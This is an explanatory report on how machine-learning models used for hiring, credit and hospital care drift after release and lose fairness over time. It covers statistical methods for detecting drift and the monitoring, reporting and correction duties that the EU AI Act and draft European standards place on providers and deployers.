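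Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which it does, roughly that the model's influence on the data is small enough. When that influence is strong, a stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. Hardt assumes that the target has at least a small component that does not depend on the model, such as an item's intrinsic quality. Suitably regularised retraining then converges towards that component, even when the model strongly influences the data.

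For the ranking tool, the stable component might be applicants' real ability. But if the labels are recruiters' decisions, a constant prejudice among recruiters is also independent of the model, so retraining could converge towards that prejudice too. The result also seems to help little when the people who could correct the model never appear in the data, as in the diploma example.

### What the AI Act says about feedback

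Article 10(2)(f), one of two provisions that deal directly with feedback, requires providers to examine data for bias, with particular attention to feedback loops. In the European Commission's consolidated text, that duty applies to training, validation and testing data, so it covers a provider that builds a new version of the ranking tool from records of whom employers hired.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. Read literally, this requirement does not cover a tool that stays fixed in use and that the provider retrains once a year. Article 10(2)(f) covers much of what this leaves out, and Article 15(1) requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

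Neither feedback provision clearly covers a model that nobody retrains but whose predictions change people's lives, such as a lender's model that pushes borrowers into default. The provider would have to address that risk under Article 9's general duty.

The European Parliament and Council left the wording of Article 15(4) unchanged in 2026. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* applies the provision to recruitment by asking which inputs a system learns from after release, such as its own outputs, human feedback or decisions, and how the provider assesses their effect on data quality and fairness.

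### How common is ageing?

The often-quoted figure that 91% of models deteriorate with time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested four standard types of model on 32 data sets, deliberately choosing data without abrupt changes. For each of the 128 combinations, they ran 20,000 simulated releases. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data and compared its error at release with its error on data from a randomly chosen later date.

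One study found deterioration in 91% of the combinations of model and data set, but some models stayed accurate for years. On one data set, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model remained accurate, so the age of the data does not determine when a model fails.

The 91% figure is a weak guide to systems that judge people. Of the 32 data sets, 15 concerned flight delays and 11 share prices, and the figure is the share of combinations that deteriorated, which doesn't show how badly they did so. One finding is relevant to fairness. When Vela and colleagues retrained a model of hospital waiting times on successive three-month periods, the patients' average age and gender sometimes raised the prediction, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect.

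### Hospital models before and during the pandemic

Hospital records cover enough years to test how a model's performance changes over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 at a Boston hospital and tested them on patients up to 2019. Performance fell most in predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, where AUC dropped by up to 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, this meant about one more missed case. Performance changed less for the models predicting death and the need for mechanical ventilation.

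Guo and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline with methods that learn patterns common to all periods, and with group distributionally robust optimization (DRO), treating each period as a group. Neither approach did better overall than ordinary training on the same data.

The pandemic caused much faster changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from a widely used sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

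This is evidence of disruption, but the researchers did not measure whether accuracy fell. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* gives clearer evidence of lower accuracy. It examined automatically built models that predict death after surgery. Every type of model tested became significantly worse during the pandemic, and training only on the most recent data did not make them more robust.

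Other hospital models have lost little or no accuracy over time. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained ten models, each on data from a different year between 2008 and 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data predicted death with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model and 0.881 for the best, which used data from 2013. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* found no measurable decline over ten months of live use in a model that predicted the length of operations, despite high staff turnover during part of that period.

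A decline can also be too small to matter. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, every model became less accurate between January 2017 and March 2019. When the researchers projected the trend to 2030, the loss of clinical benefit was insignificant for the best model but significant for a neural network. Projecting two years of data that far ahead is risky, but the difference suggests that the loss depends on the choice of model.

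### Fairness over time

Most of these studies measured performance for all patients together. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked at groups separately, using 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured their performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also ran a second version of each model, updating it whenever its calibration for the whole population deteriorated.

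| Gap between groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white patients | Grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and white patients | Stable, although overall accuracy fell | Stable |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Returned to near its original size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew less |
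| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Grew | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, but larger in later years than without updates |

The last row shows that the gap between men and women can shrink without the model improving for either group. Calibration worsened for men and stayed the same for women. Updating the model then corrected the predictions for men more than those for women, which restored the gap. This is probably because men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update that aims to fix the overall average mostly fixes the results for men.

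A growing gap between groups does not always mean that the smaller group is at a disadvantage. All three models were more accurate for women than for men at the start.

Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. They also had too few patients to study other racial groups. Still, the study followed more than 1.5 million operations over the ten years after the training year, and it is good evidence that fairness can improve or worsen after release.

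Evidence from outside health care is more limited. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap between racial groups on a measure of equal opportunity ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points across test years. It varied most in 2020–2021, but the study simulated recession conditions for that period, so the result is weak evidence of what happened to real borrowers.

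The data a provider uses for retraining also affects how fair the system is. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research in which retraining on all the data collected so far produced different patterns of fairness from retraining on only the latest batch. For the ranking tool, the full history would include more applications from group B, but also more of the old recruiters' decisions. The latest batch would be more current, but might contain very few people from group B whom employers had hired.

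## How is drift detected, and who must act on it?

In the new application form example, group B's false rejection rate rose from 12% to 18% while the overall rate barely changed. Neither the employer nor the provider would notice this in their normal work. To find it, someone has to compare new applications with old ones, count errors when outcomes become known, or estimate the error rate from the tool's own scores.

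### Comparing new applications with old ones

A comparison of inputs can start on the first day, because it needs no outcomes. The most widely used measure in credit scoring, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), is the population stability index (PSI). It divides an input into categories and compares their shares:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

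Here $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the reference data and $q_i$ its share in the new data. Suppose 50% of applicants in the reference data have a domestic diploma, 30% have one from another EU country and 20% have one from outside the EU. A year later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is then

$$(-0.1)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + 0 + (0.1)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063$$

A value below 0.1 conventionally means no substantial change, so the provider gets no alarm even though the share of applicants with a diploma from outside the EU has grown by half. *A critical review* gives 0.25 as the customary threshold for a substantial change, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data quality measures for medical AI, gives 0.2.

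Fixed limits also don't account for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, two samples differ by chance, and this raises the index. The table shows the value the index would exceed by chance 5% of the time, using a standard approximation and a reference set of 10,000 applications.

| New applications | Three categories | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.171 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
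| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

With 100 new applications and ten categories, the index would exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time without any drift. With 1,000 applications and three categories, an index of 0.063 is about ten times what chance would explain, yet it falls below the customary limit of 0.1. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) also criticises the limits of 0.10 and 0.25 because they correspond to no stated false alarm rate, and it proposes tests whose rate the provider can set in advance. These tests are an improvement, but with enough applications they will also flag changes too small to matter.

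Pooling data across customers also hides changes at individual employers. If the shift in diplomas happens at one employer that supplies 5% of all applications, the index for the whole customer base is about 0.0002. The provider should therefore calculate the index separately for each employer, or at least the larger ones.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It suits numerical inputs, which do not need to be grouped into categories first. If 40% of applicants used to have less than five years of experience and 50% do now, and this is the largest gap, the result is 0.10. When 1,000 new applications are compared with 10,000 reference applications, a result above about 0.045 is significant at the 5% level. The threshold rises to about 0.14 if there are only 100 new applications.

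A provider that runs many such tests will get false alarms. If it tests 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Repeating the same test frequently also leads to false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a benchmark of drift tests, simulates 30 days of daily monitoring. Over that period, one test run daily at the 5% level would produce 1.5 false alarms on average.

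Tests of one input at a time also miss changes in how inputs combine. If 30% of applicants have a foreign diploma and 30% have a career gap, the share with both can rise from 9% to 20% without changing either figure. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), KS tests with the Bonferroni correction missed between 0% and 91% of simulated shifts in the inputs' averages, depending on the setting, and between 53% and 98% of changes in their spread. When only the relationships between inputs changed, the tests missed 95% of the changes in every setting, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

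A classifier-based test can detect such changes. The provider mixes old and new applications and trains a second model to tell them apart. If that model does no better than chance on applications it was not trained on (an AUC of about 0.5), the test has found no drift. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring* objects that these tests give a yes-or-no answer without a confidence interval or a measure of the drift's size. The objection is a little harsh, since the AUC is a rough measure of size, but there is no agreed AUC at which to raise an alarm.

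Comparing inputs cannot establish whether the tool now makes more mistakes. The employer's new form would trigger almost any of these tests, because the qualifications field has changed for everyone, but the result would not show that the change had disadvantaged group B. If the jobs change while the applications stay the same, the tests will detect nothing.

### Counting errors once outcomes are known

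The direct approach is to wait until the provider knows who was qualified and count how many of them the tool turned down. The number of cases needed to detect a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm, in a test that looks only for increases, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the provider learns the result for 50 qualified people from group B each month, detection takes this long:

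| Group B's rate rises from 12% to | Known cases needed | Time at 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 775 | 15½ months |
| 18% | 205 | 4 months |
| 24% | 56 | 1 month |

If those 50 people are a tenth of the qualified group B applicants whom the tool ranks, about 120 more of these applicants lose an interview during the four months than would have at the old rate. The formula also treats the 12% as exact, but the provider measured it on about 800 people. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the 205 cases to about 290, which would take nearly six months to collect.

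Checking early to save time raises the false alarm rate. A provider that runs a separate 5% test on each month's cases has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. In the classic version, each wrongful rejection adds ln(0.18/0.12), or 0.41, to a running total, and each qualified person whom the tool puts forward changes it by ln(0.82/0.88), or −0.07. The provider raises an alarm when the total reaches 2.77, and starts again from zero if it falls to −1.56. When the true rate is 18%, a run ends after about 130 cases on average, instead of 205. Each restart adds another risk of a false alarm, so a provider that expects to monitor for years would set the upper limit higher.

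This test requires the provider to specify in advance the rise it is looking for, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of dividing it into an older and a newer part. When the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a calculated margin, it discards the older part and signals drift. This flexibility requires far more data. With a common version of the margin and a 5% error level, ADWIN would detect a jump in the error rate from 12% to 18% after roughly 1,050 cases, given as many from before the jump for comparison. At 50 cases a month, that would take 21 months. ADWIN is much better suited to a bank that learns within days whether thousands of payments were fraudulent than to a hiring tool.

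### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods try to avoid the wait. One reweights old test results to match the new applicants. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified people with a domestic diploma, 8% of those with one from elsewhere in the EU and 18% of the rest. If the same share of each category is qualified, the overall rate is 9.0% with the old mix of 50/30/20 and 10.2% with the new mix of 40/30/30. The provider can make this calculation on the day the mix changes. But as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, the method assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. The paper also notes that most research of this kind makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, whereas in practice the population and the quality of the data may change together. This could happen if an employer introduced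 a new form while recruiting in a new region.

Other methods use the model's confidence scores. The simplest assumes the scores are accurate. Suppose 300 people from group B apply, and the tool puts forward 170 and turns down 130. According to its scores, 133 of the 170 and 18 of the 130 are qualified, which gives a false rejection rate of 18 in 151, or 12%. If the new form has made the tool misread foreign qualifications, 29 of the 130 might actually be qualified, making the true rate 18%. The estimate would still be 12%, because it is calculated from the faulty scores.

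More refined versions first compare confidence with accuracy on data with known outcomes. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes one that sets a confidence threshold on the original data, then estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above it. If the tool was right in 85% of test cases and 85% of all test cases had a confidence above 0.7, then its estimated accuracy is 78% in a month when only 78% of cases exceed 0.7.

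These estimates can be far off. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods for estimating precision and sensitivity, the share of actual positives a model finds. In one set of results, from image data with synthetic shifts, taking the model's probabilities at face value gave an average error of about 40 percentage points. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each class reduced the error to 8.5 points, which matched the best result. Hiring data may behave differently, but an error of 8.5 points would still hide a six-point rise in group B's false rejections.

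*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to relying only on the monitored model, whose biases grow once the data shift. It proposes combining that model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measuring how well the original model agrees with the combination. This improved the estimates across many data sets. For the ranking tool, though, the second model might share the first one's bias against certain names or schools, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of fairness.

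### Reviewing a sample of rejections

An employer using a hiring tool may never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, however long it waits, because it has performance data only for the people it hired. If the tool starts rejecting qualified applicants more often, the employer therefore has less evidence of the tool's mistakes, and the performance of the people it hires may look as good as before.

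The employer can fill this gap with the same kind of blind review that the provider used to check old labels. Each month or quarter, it has two recruiters review a random sample of rejected applications. In the example of 300 applicants, 14% of the people rejected were qualified at the old error rate and 22% at the new one. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 133 rejected applications from group B. At ten minutes per application, the two recruiters would spend about 44 hours between them. That is little time for a large employer, and smaller ones could pool their samples through the provider.

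The sample has to be random because complaints come mostly from people who suspect a mistake, and applications just below the cut-off are more likely than others to be good. An employer can review more of these, but it must then give each one less weight in the estimate. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring* describes a related method that tracks gradual changes in the data and has people label selected cases when its estimate becomes too uncertain.

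Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly pass one unqualified application in twenty, their estimate of the share of qualified people among the rejected will be about four percentage points too high. If their standard stays the same, most of this error cancels out when the provider compares one quarter with the next. A gradual change in their standard would look like drift in the tool, so it helps to mix in old applications that earlier reviewers judged.

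### Choosing a response

An alarm is a reason to look for the cause before changing the model. If the cause is the employer's new form, the easiest fix is to restore the free-text box or update the software that reads applications so that it matches foreign diplomas to their equivalents. If the cause lies elsewhere, the provider has several options.

| Response | When it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
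| Recalibrate the scores | The share of qualified applicants has changed | Does not change who ranks above whom |
| Retrain the model | Inputs now mean something different | Needs recent labels that the provider can trust |
| Restrict the use | The problem affects one country, employer or kind of job | Recruiters there decide without the tool |
| Withdraw the tool | No safe use remains, or the cause is unknown and the harm serious | The same, for every customer |

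Recalibration converts old scores into new ones without changing the model. It is quick and needs few labels. But if the provider uses one conversion for everyone, a person ranked 101st stays 101st, and an employer that interviews the top 100 still does not interview them. Separate conversions for groups A and B would change the order and raise the same legal questions as separate thresholds.

Retraining can change the order, but it can also introduce a bias that no earlier version had. Suppose the provider retrains on 6,000 recent decisions, of which 4,000 come from one large new customer. Recruiters there invite 80% of qualified people from group A and 50% from group B, while the other employers invite 80% and 76%. If the groups' shares are the same at every employer, the combined data show invitations for 80% of qualified people in group A and only 59% in group B. The new version learns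 that gap and applies it at every employer, including those whose recruiters had treated the groups almost equally.

Before a new version replaces the old one, the provider should run both on the same test applications, using labels it trusts, and compare error rates by group. It should also keep the old version so that it can go back. The old version's faults are better known, though it isn't always the safer choice.

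### Logs and the employer's part

The Act divides responsibility for detecting drift and acting on it between the employer and the provider. For the ranking tool, the duties in Chapter III, which include logging, monitoring by the employer, and correction, start on 2 December 2027.

High-risk systems must record events automatically. Under the draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, these records are meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor how the system operates. Its examples of events include changes in prediction accuracy and in measures of data quality. The draft was still open for comment in May 2026.

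The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for the ranking tool, because judging a new employee's first year takes at least twelve months, and detecting a rise from 12% to 15% took more than fifteen in the example above. Where harm is irreversible, the draft standard would require the logs to be kept until that harm can be identified and attributed. A lost job opportunity probably counts as irreversible harm, although data protection law also limits how long anyone may keep applicants' data. The logs need to record which version and settings produced each score. Ordinary logs won't contain ethnicity, so the employer also needs to be able to link them to group data it holds separately.

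*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. The employer's monitoring therefore depends on the quality of the provider's instructions. If the instructions cover only the overall rejection rate, the employer can follow them faithfully and miss what happened to group B. Better instructions would specify the size of the review sample, the counts to make for each group and the result at which the employer should contact the provider.

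To the extent that a deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. An employer that redesigns its form controls that input, so it shares responsibility for the change that harmed group B.

An employer must stop using the tool if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. It must stop whether or not the provider agrees that there is a problem, and must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A bank that must already have internal governance rules under financial services law meets the monitoring duty by following those rules.

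### The provider's monitoring plan

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. A provider that only waits for complaints would not satisfy this requirement. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

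Under Article 72, deployers "may" supply the data. Apart from the duty to inform the provider where relevant, neither Article 26 nor Article 72 clearly obliges an employer to share regular figures, so the provider has to secure them by contract. Law enforcement authorities that deploy these systems do not have to share sensitive operational data at all, which leaves a gap in the provider's data in an area where errors can be especially harmful.

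The monitoring must follow a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission could impose a common template for this plan. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in 2026 to give providers more flexibility, and instead required the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the duties of Annex III system providers begin, so they would be unwise to wait for the guidance.

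A plan for the ranking tool could commit the provider to comparing inputs for each large employer every month and collecting the results of blind reviews every quarter. It would set the alarm levels in advance, for the same reason that the release test needs a preset threshold, and name the person who can suspend the tool. It should also state how large a rise the reviews can detect, and how fast. Fifty known cases a month are too few to reliably detect a three-point rise within a quarter.

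Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A hospital example comes from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm levels on the ward. When the first system's provider recalibrates its model on newer patients, the model becomes more accurate. But its scores now mean something different, so the second system may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed. A tool that ranks job applicants using data from another company's CV reader could drift in the same way.

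### Correction and incident reports

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a list of provider duties that includes corrective action, keeping logs and assessing conformity. All four responses in the table above could count as corrective action, and Article 20 initially leaves the choice to the provider.

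Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

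Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" would be reportable. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. The draft also counts a significant drop in accuracy as an incident or malfunction, which becomes reportable if it leads to serious harm.

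It is less clear whether group B's 18% would be reportable. The tool does not exclude group B, since 82% of its qualified members still get through. But another of the Commission's examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, which suggests that high error rates can be enough. The large gap between 18% and 5.5%, repeated across many employers, would make a fairly strong case for reporting.

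The two-day limit might also apply if the same fault breaks equality law in several countries at once. But a widespread infringement has to harm people's "collective interests", and the draft's examples of these are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, with no mention of fair hiring.

Gradual drift also has no obvious moment at which a provider "becomes aware" of it. An alarm level in the monitoring plan would define one. Since a higher level would delay that moment, a provider has a reason to set it high, so an authority has reason to ask how the provider chose it.

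After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the system. But it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs as possible alterations. A provider that wants to retrain quickly should therefore inform the authority first and preserve the old model, its data and its logs.

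Providers may have to work with the draft guidance for some time. Article 73 required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The same page gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for Annex III systems. The amendments did not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, but these articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until that date.

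### When a repair counts as a substantial modification

A repaired system can count as new and need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. This happens if the repair is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines that as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. If an employer or another third party makes such a change, it becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

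Drift alone does not meet this definition, because it is a change in the world rather than in the system. Retraining may well meet it. Schnurr describes a borderline case in which a company retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. He also considers an employer that changes the scoring weights or lowers the cut-off through the vendor's settings, and a vendor that replaces the underlying language model. All three could change the risks, and he asks the Commission to clarify which changes meet the definition, if possible with numerical thresholds.

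Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. The general definition covers only changes "not foreseen or planned", which suggests that a provider could similarly plan for a tool it retrains once a year. The provider could specify that it will retrain annually on reviewed applications from the same countries, and release the result only if the groups' false rejection rates differ by no more than five percentage points. A plan to "update the model as needed" would be too vague about the resulting risks to serve the same purpose. Schnurr observes that how broadly a provider defines the initial assessment also determines who bears the cost of later ones.

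The law's treatment of a change that only makes the tool fairer is less certain. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr summarises, the test is whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under the AI Act's definition, the test is only whether compliance "is affected", which could include an improvement. The consequences may be manageable, since the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself and the product guide does not require new tests of aspects that the change leaves untouched.

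### Drift in systems already on the market

These duties may never apply to a tool that is on sale before 2 December 2027, because Article 111(2) exempts it unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers all "operators", including deployers, so an employer using such a tool would also have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it or stop using it.

The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, and the prohibitions in Article 5 apply to old systems too. AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border databases, fall under a separate rule in Article 111(1) (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

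Since drift does not change a system's design, it cannot end the exemption. Suppose the provider released the ranking tool in November 2027, and two years later group B's false rejection rate has doubled. If the provider leaves the tool alone, the Act requires no monitoring plan, correction or incident report. If it retrains the tool to fix the problem, it may have to comply with all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the exemption, the Act does not require anyone to look for a gap between groups, though equality law still applies and an employer that learns of one could face claims.

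It is unclear how much repair the exemption allows. The recitals to the 2026 amendments state both that the design must remain "unchanged" and that a "significant change" ends the exemption, which leaves the effect of minor changes uncertain. Recital 177 of the original Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. It also mentions changes of intended purpose, which Article 111(2) does not. On that reading, correcting the software that reads foreign diplomas might leave the exemption in place, while retraining the whole model might end it.

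A provider of an old tool may also have no record that it foresaw the retraining, because it may never have carried out a conformity assessment under the Act. A provider of a new tool can document its planned retraining in that assessment. The provider of an old tool could carry out an assessment voluntarily before December 2027 and document the updates it expects to make, although Article 111(2) does not guarantee that an authority would accept this.

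## How do the three scenarios enter a provider's risk management file?

By the time the ranking tool is ready for sale, the provider has test results, blind reviews of old applications and alarm levels, probably kept by different teams. Article 9 requires the provider to use this material to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The records behind that decision make up the risk management file, a term borrowed from medical device safety.

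Article 9 lists the steps of risk management but doesn't explain how to carry them out. The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is meant to fill that gap. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, and the Commission has asked them to write the standards that support the Act.

### The process in the draft standard

The draft adapts a method from product safety, and its contents list shows the order of work:

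1. **Prepare.** Managers adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider turns it into criteria, writes a plan and assigns competent staff.
2. **Analyse.** The provider describes the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the system's relevant characteristics. It then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.
3. **Estimate and evaluate.** It estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria.
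4. **Control.** It chooses measures in a fixed order of preference, checks that they work and evaluates the residual risk.
5. **Judge the whole.** It evaluates the overall residual risk and reviews the risk management process.
6. **Keep going.** It collects and reviews information before and after release, and acts on it.

According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page that reproduces many of the draft's definitions, the draft takes its definition of harm from an international guide on product safety and extends it to include "interference with fundamental rights". Such interference counts even if it causes no detriment and the person affected doesn't know about it. An applicant from group B who loses points for a foreign diploma has therefore arguably suffered harm even if she still gets an interview. A provider that counts only lost interviews underestimates the harm.

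Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as in the Act. One note adds that severity need not be a number. Another says that probability includes people's chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, and rejected applicants have almost no such chance.

### Where the standards stand

Providers cannot yet rely on this draft. The responsible committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN opened the formal comment stage on 7 May 2026. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments until 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

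The standard on bias, prEN 18283, also exists as a draft, which DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to November 2026. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices. The planned standard on data sets, prEN 18284, would define ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*. Article 10 lacks this guidance. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlined a June 2025 version with sections on removing bias from labels and keeping test data independent. In October 2026 the European Parliament's research service still listed prEN 18284 as under development.

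Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. Once the reference is published, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17, on quality management. Following it would not give the ranking tool's provider a presumption that its data or residual risks meet the Act's requirements.

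EN 18286 reached the Official Journal three months after adoption. If the risk management standard appears on schedule and takes as long, providers could rely on it from about the end of June 2027, five months before their duties begin. CEN and CENELEC missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the whole set of standards, so a provider would be unwise to wait for it.

### Deciding what is acceptable

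The draft requires the provider to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels. The provider therefore has to choose those levels itself, and it should do so before it sees the estimates.

For the ranking tool, one criterion could be the limit used earlier, which requires 95% confidence that the false rejection rates of groups A and B differ by no more than five percentage points. On its own, this would let the provider pass by making the tool worse for group A. Another criterion should therefore rule out any correction that raises either group's rate. The provider also needs a rule that applies whatever the test results. For example, if the tool subtracts points because someone belongs to a protected group, the provider must remove that feature or not release the tool.

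According to the draft, consultation is useful for setting such criteria. Those who can speak for affected people include charities, community organisations and independent experts, whom the draft calls "proxies", a term unrelated to proxy variables. These representatives might see the five-point limit differently from the provider. With 3,000 qualified applicants from group B a year, a five-point gap means 150 more of them lose out than would at group A's rate.

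### Estimating the three risks

Suppose employers use the tool on 20,000 applicants a year. Half are qualified, and group B makes up 30% of both the qualified and the unqualified applicants. That makes 7,000 qualified people in group A and 3,000 in group B. With false rejection rates of 8% for group A and 24% for group B, the tool wrongly turns down 560 people in group A and 720 in group B.

The probability of harm, here a wrongful rejection, is 24% for one qualified person from group B. The probability that the tool will wrongly reject at least one such person this year is practically 100%. Product safety mostly deals with accidents that are rare for any one user, but a ranking tool makes mistakes every week. The file should give both the rate per person and the number of wrongful rejections per year. If the provider doubles its sales, the rate stays at 24% but the yearly number rises to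 1,440, which is a good reason to reopen the file.

The 24% is also only as reliable as the labels used to measure it. Suppose the provider measured it against recruiters' decisions, and recruiters had passed over 40% of the qualified people in group B. Of 3,000 qualified applicants, 1,200 would then resemble people labelled unqualified. If the tool treats these 1,200 like the other qualified applicants, it wrongly rejects 24% of all 3,000, or 720 people. If it has learned to reject all 1,200, it also rejects 24% of the remaining 1,800, or 432 people, for a total of 1,632.

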